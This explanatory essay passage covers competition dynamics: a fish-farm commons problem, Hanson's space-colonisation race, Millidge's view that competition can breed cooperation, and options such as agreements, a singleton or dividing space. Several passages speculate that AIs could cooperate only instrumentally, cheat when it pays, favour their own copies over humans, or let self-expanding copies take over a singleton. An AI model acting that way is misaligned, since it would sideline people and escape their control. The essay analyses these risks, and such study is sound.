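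Competition can also make every competitor worse off, whichever goals win. In one of Alexander's examples, 1,000 fish farms share a lake. Each would earn $1,000 a month, but its waste costs every farm $1 a month, so they all earn nothing. Filters that cost $300 a month would leave each farm with $700. But if one owner switched off the filter, that farm would earn $999 and the others $699, so every owner is tempted to do it.

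Nintil replies that niceness can win if people are about 95 percent selfish instead of completely selfish. Suppose this means that an owner values another owner's dollar at five cents. Switching off the filter saves the owner $300, costs the owner $1 and does harm to other owners that the owner values at about $50, so it is still worth doing. The owner would have reason to keep the filter on only if the waste cost about 6,000 farms $1 each. A little kindness therefore helps most when the harm is spread over many victims, and owners who lack it would still earn more.

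Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, models a similar problem among space colonists. No one can enforce ownership of an empty star system, so whoever lands first keeps it. Colonists build up resources and then launch *N* "seeds" towards other stars, and one in *A* seeds survives the journey. At the front of the expansion, the average number of surviving seeds, *N*/*A*, must equal 1. If it were higher, some colonists could leave a little earlier or fly a little farther, still replace themselves and pull ahead. The colonists at the front therefore spend all their growth on speed.

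The colonists would also devote many resources to protecting their seeds. If one seed in a trillion survives the journey without extra protection, halving the danger at each point raises the odds to one in a million, and halving it again raises them to one in a thousand. Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that consumes the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. Colonists who fell behind would hurry after the front instead of building lasting civilisations.

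If all the colonists wanted to use the stars for something, they would gain by agreeing to slow down. Suppose two equal civilisations would split everything equally whether or not they raced, but racing would burn 60 percent of it. Each would end up with 20 percent of the original total after a race and 50 percent after a deal. Locusts would refuse the deal because they want to race, so agreement can prevent this waste only among agents that dislike it.

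Hanson's result also depends on how far the seeds fly. *Space races* points out that his colonists make short journeys and so go through many generations, which gives selection time to work. A model with much longer flights needs few generations and limited resources, but it was not designed for maximum speed, and competition might change its colonists' plans too. Hanson (2008) wrote that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era, so his wildfire is best understood as a prediction of what happens if they fail to coordinate.

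### Whether competition produces good values

In a December 2025 keynote, Millidge questioned whether long competition destroys everything except the drive to grow. Plankton compete fiercely in an ocean that is much the same everywhere, yet there are many kinds. Organisms cannot spend the same energy on two abilities, so they specialise, and each new species creates opportunities for others. When one species becomes very common, others gain by specialising in defeating it.

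Human values also developed under harsh competition. Millidge argues that affection and friendship helped people cooperate, while anger and envy made them punish cheats and resist anyone who became too powerful. Societies later turned these drives into ideas such as justice, honour and liberalism, which let larger groups work together. He thinks AIs might develop something similar, but only under certain conditions.

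| Condition | What it does | Would it hold among AIs? |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly equal power | Lets coalitions restrain any one member | Only if no AI gets far ahead |
| Gains from cooperation | Makes partners worth having | Less often if each AI has a single fixed goal |
| Cheating that others can detect and punish | Makes honesty and loyalty useful | Yes, but AIs that could read one another's minds might not need these values |
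| Memory and reputation | Makes past behaviour count | Probably, although an AI could rewrite itself |
| Good communication | Makes agreements possible | Very likely |
| Limited computing power | Makes simple rules worth following | Less and less as AI improves |

Several of these conditions could make AIs cooperate without making them kind. Suppose two agents each earn 3 per round by cooperating, 5 by cheating a partner who cooperates, and 1 after trust breaks down. If a cheated partner never forgives, cooperating earns more on average whenever the chance of another round is above 50 percent. People can rarely estimate this chance, so they follow rules such as "do not steal". A superintelligence might calculate it for every partner and cheat whenever the chance was too low.

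One reader of Millidge's talk similarly objected that a clever AI would drop friendly behaviour as soon as it stopped being useful, just as people change the way they walk as soon as they put on high heels. To this reader, real friendship means caring about a friend even when it isn't useful. Another reader pointed out that companies have reputations and keep agreements, but that a world containing only companies would be dead.

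Humans might be left out even if AIs came to care about each other. Hendrycks argues that trading favours protects people only while they have something to offer, and that humans rarely cooperate with ravens. Kinship would not protect humans either. In biology, a tendency to help relatives spreads when their relatedness is greater than the helper's loss divided by the relative's gain. Two copies of an AI have a relatedness of 1, so a tendency to help each other would spread whenever the gain exceeds the loss, but the relatedness of an AI and a human is close to zero.

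Millidge's evidence therefore supports the claim that competition can produce cooperation more strongly than the claim that people would benefit from that cooperation. The condition of roughly equal power would probably fail first between AIs and humans, and might hold much longer among AIs. He admits that he has no good answers for humans, but suggests aligning as many AIs as possible, so that they can unite against the unaligned ones, and connecting human brains to AI.

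### Ways of limiting competition

An agreement could prevent a wasteful race among agents that want to use what they win. AIs that can inspect one another's goals might trust such an agreement more easily than human governments do. But it would have to bind nearly everyone, because a few cheats could get ahead, and nobody could recall a probe already travelling near the speed of light. The parties might also agree on terms that suit all of them and give humans nothing.

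A singleton could go further and forbid anyone to create agents that value expansion for its own sake. It could also limit weapons, reproduction and the settlement of space. To enforce these rules, it would have to stop groups before they harmed anybody, and it would need enough surveillance to find them. A government with that much control could easily become a tyranny, or hold back discoveries and ways of life that would have been good.

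Selection could also continue inside the singleton. Millidge compares the danger to cancer, in which some cells multiply at the body's expense. Departments or copies that cared most about their own growth might gradually take over. If the singleton settled other stars, its distant branches would be harder to control, because a message to Alpha Centauri and its reply would take more than eight years. The singleton would have to rely on those branches to keep its goals.

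Dividing space before settlement begins would remove the reason to race. Each owner could use its share for whatever it valued without falling behind, and even Locusts could use up their own galaxies without harming their neighbours. This would work only if owners could defend their shares with few resources or if somebody enforced the division, and enforcement might again require a singleton.

An early division could also make a temporary advantage permanent, as in Davidson's example of a leading country that claims space in proportion to its output. Waiting might allow a fairer division and give people time to decide what they want. But if one side is growing faster than the rest, waiting would also strengthen that side's bargaining position.
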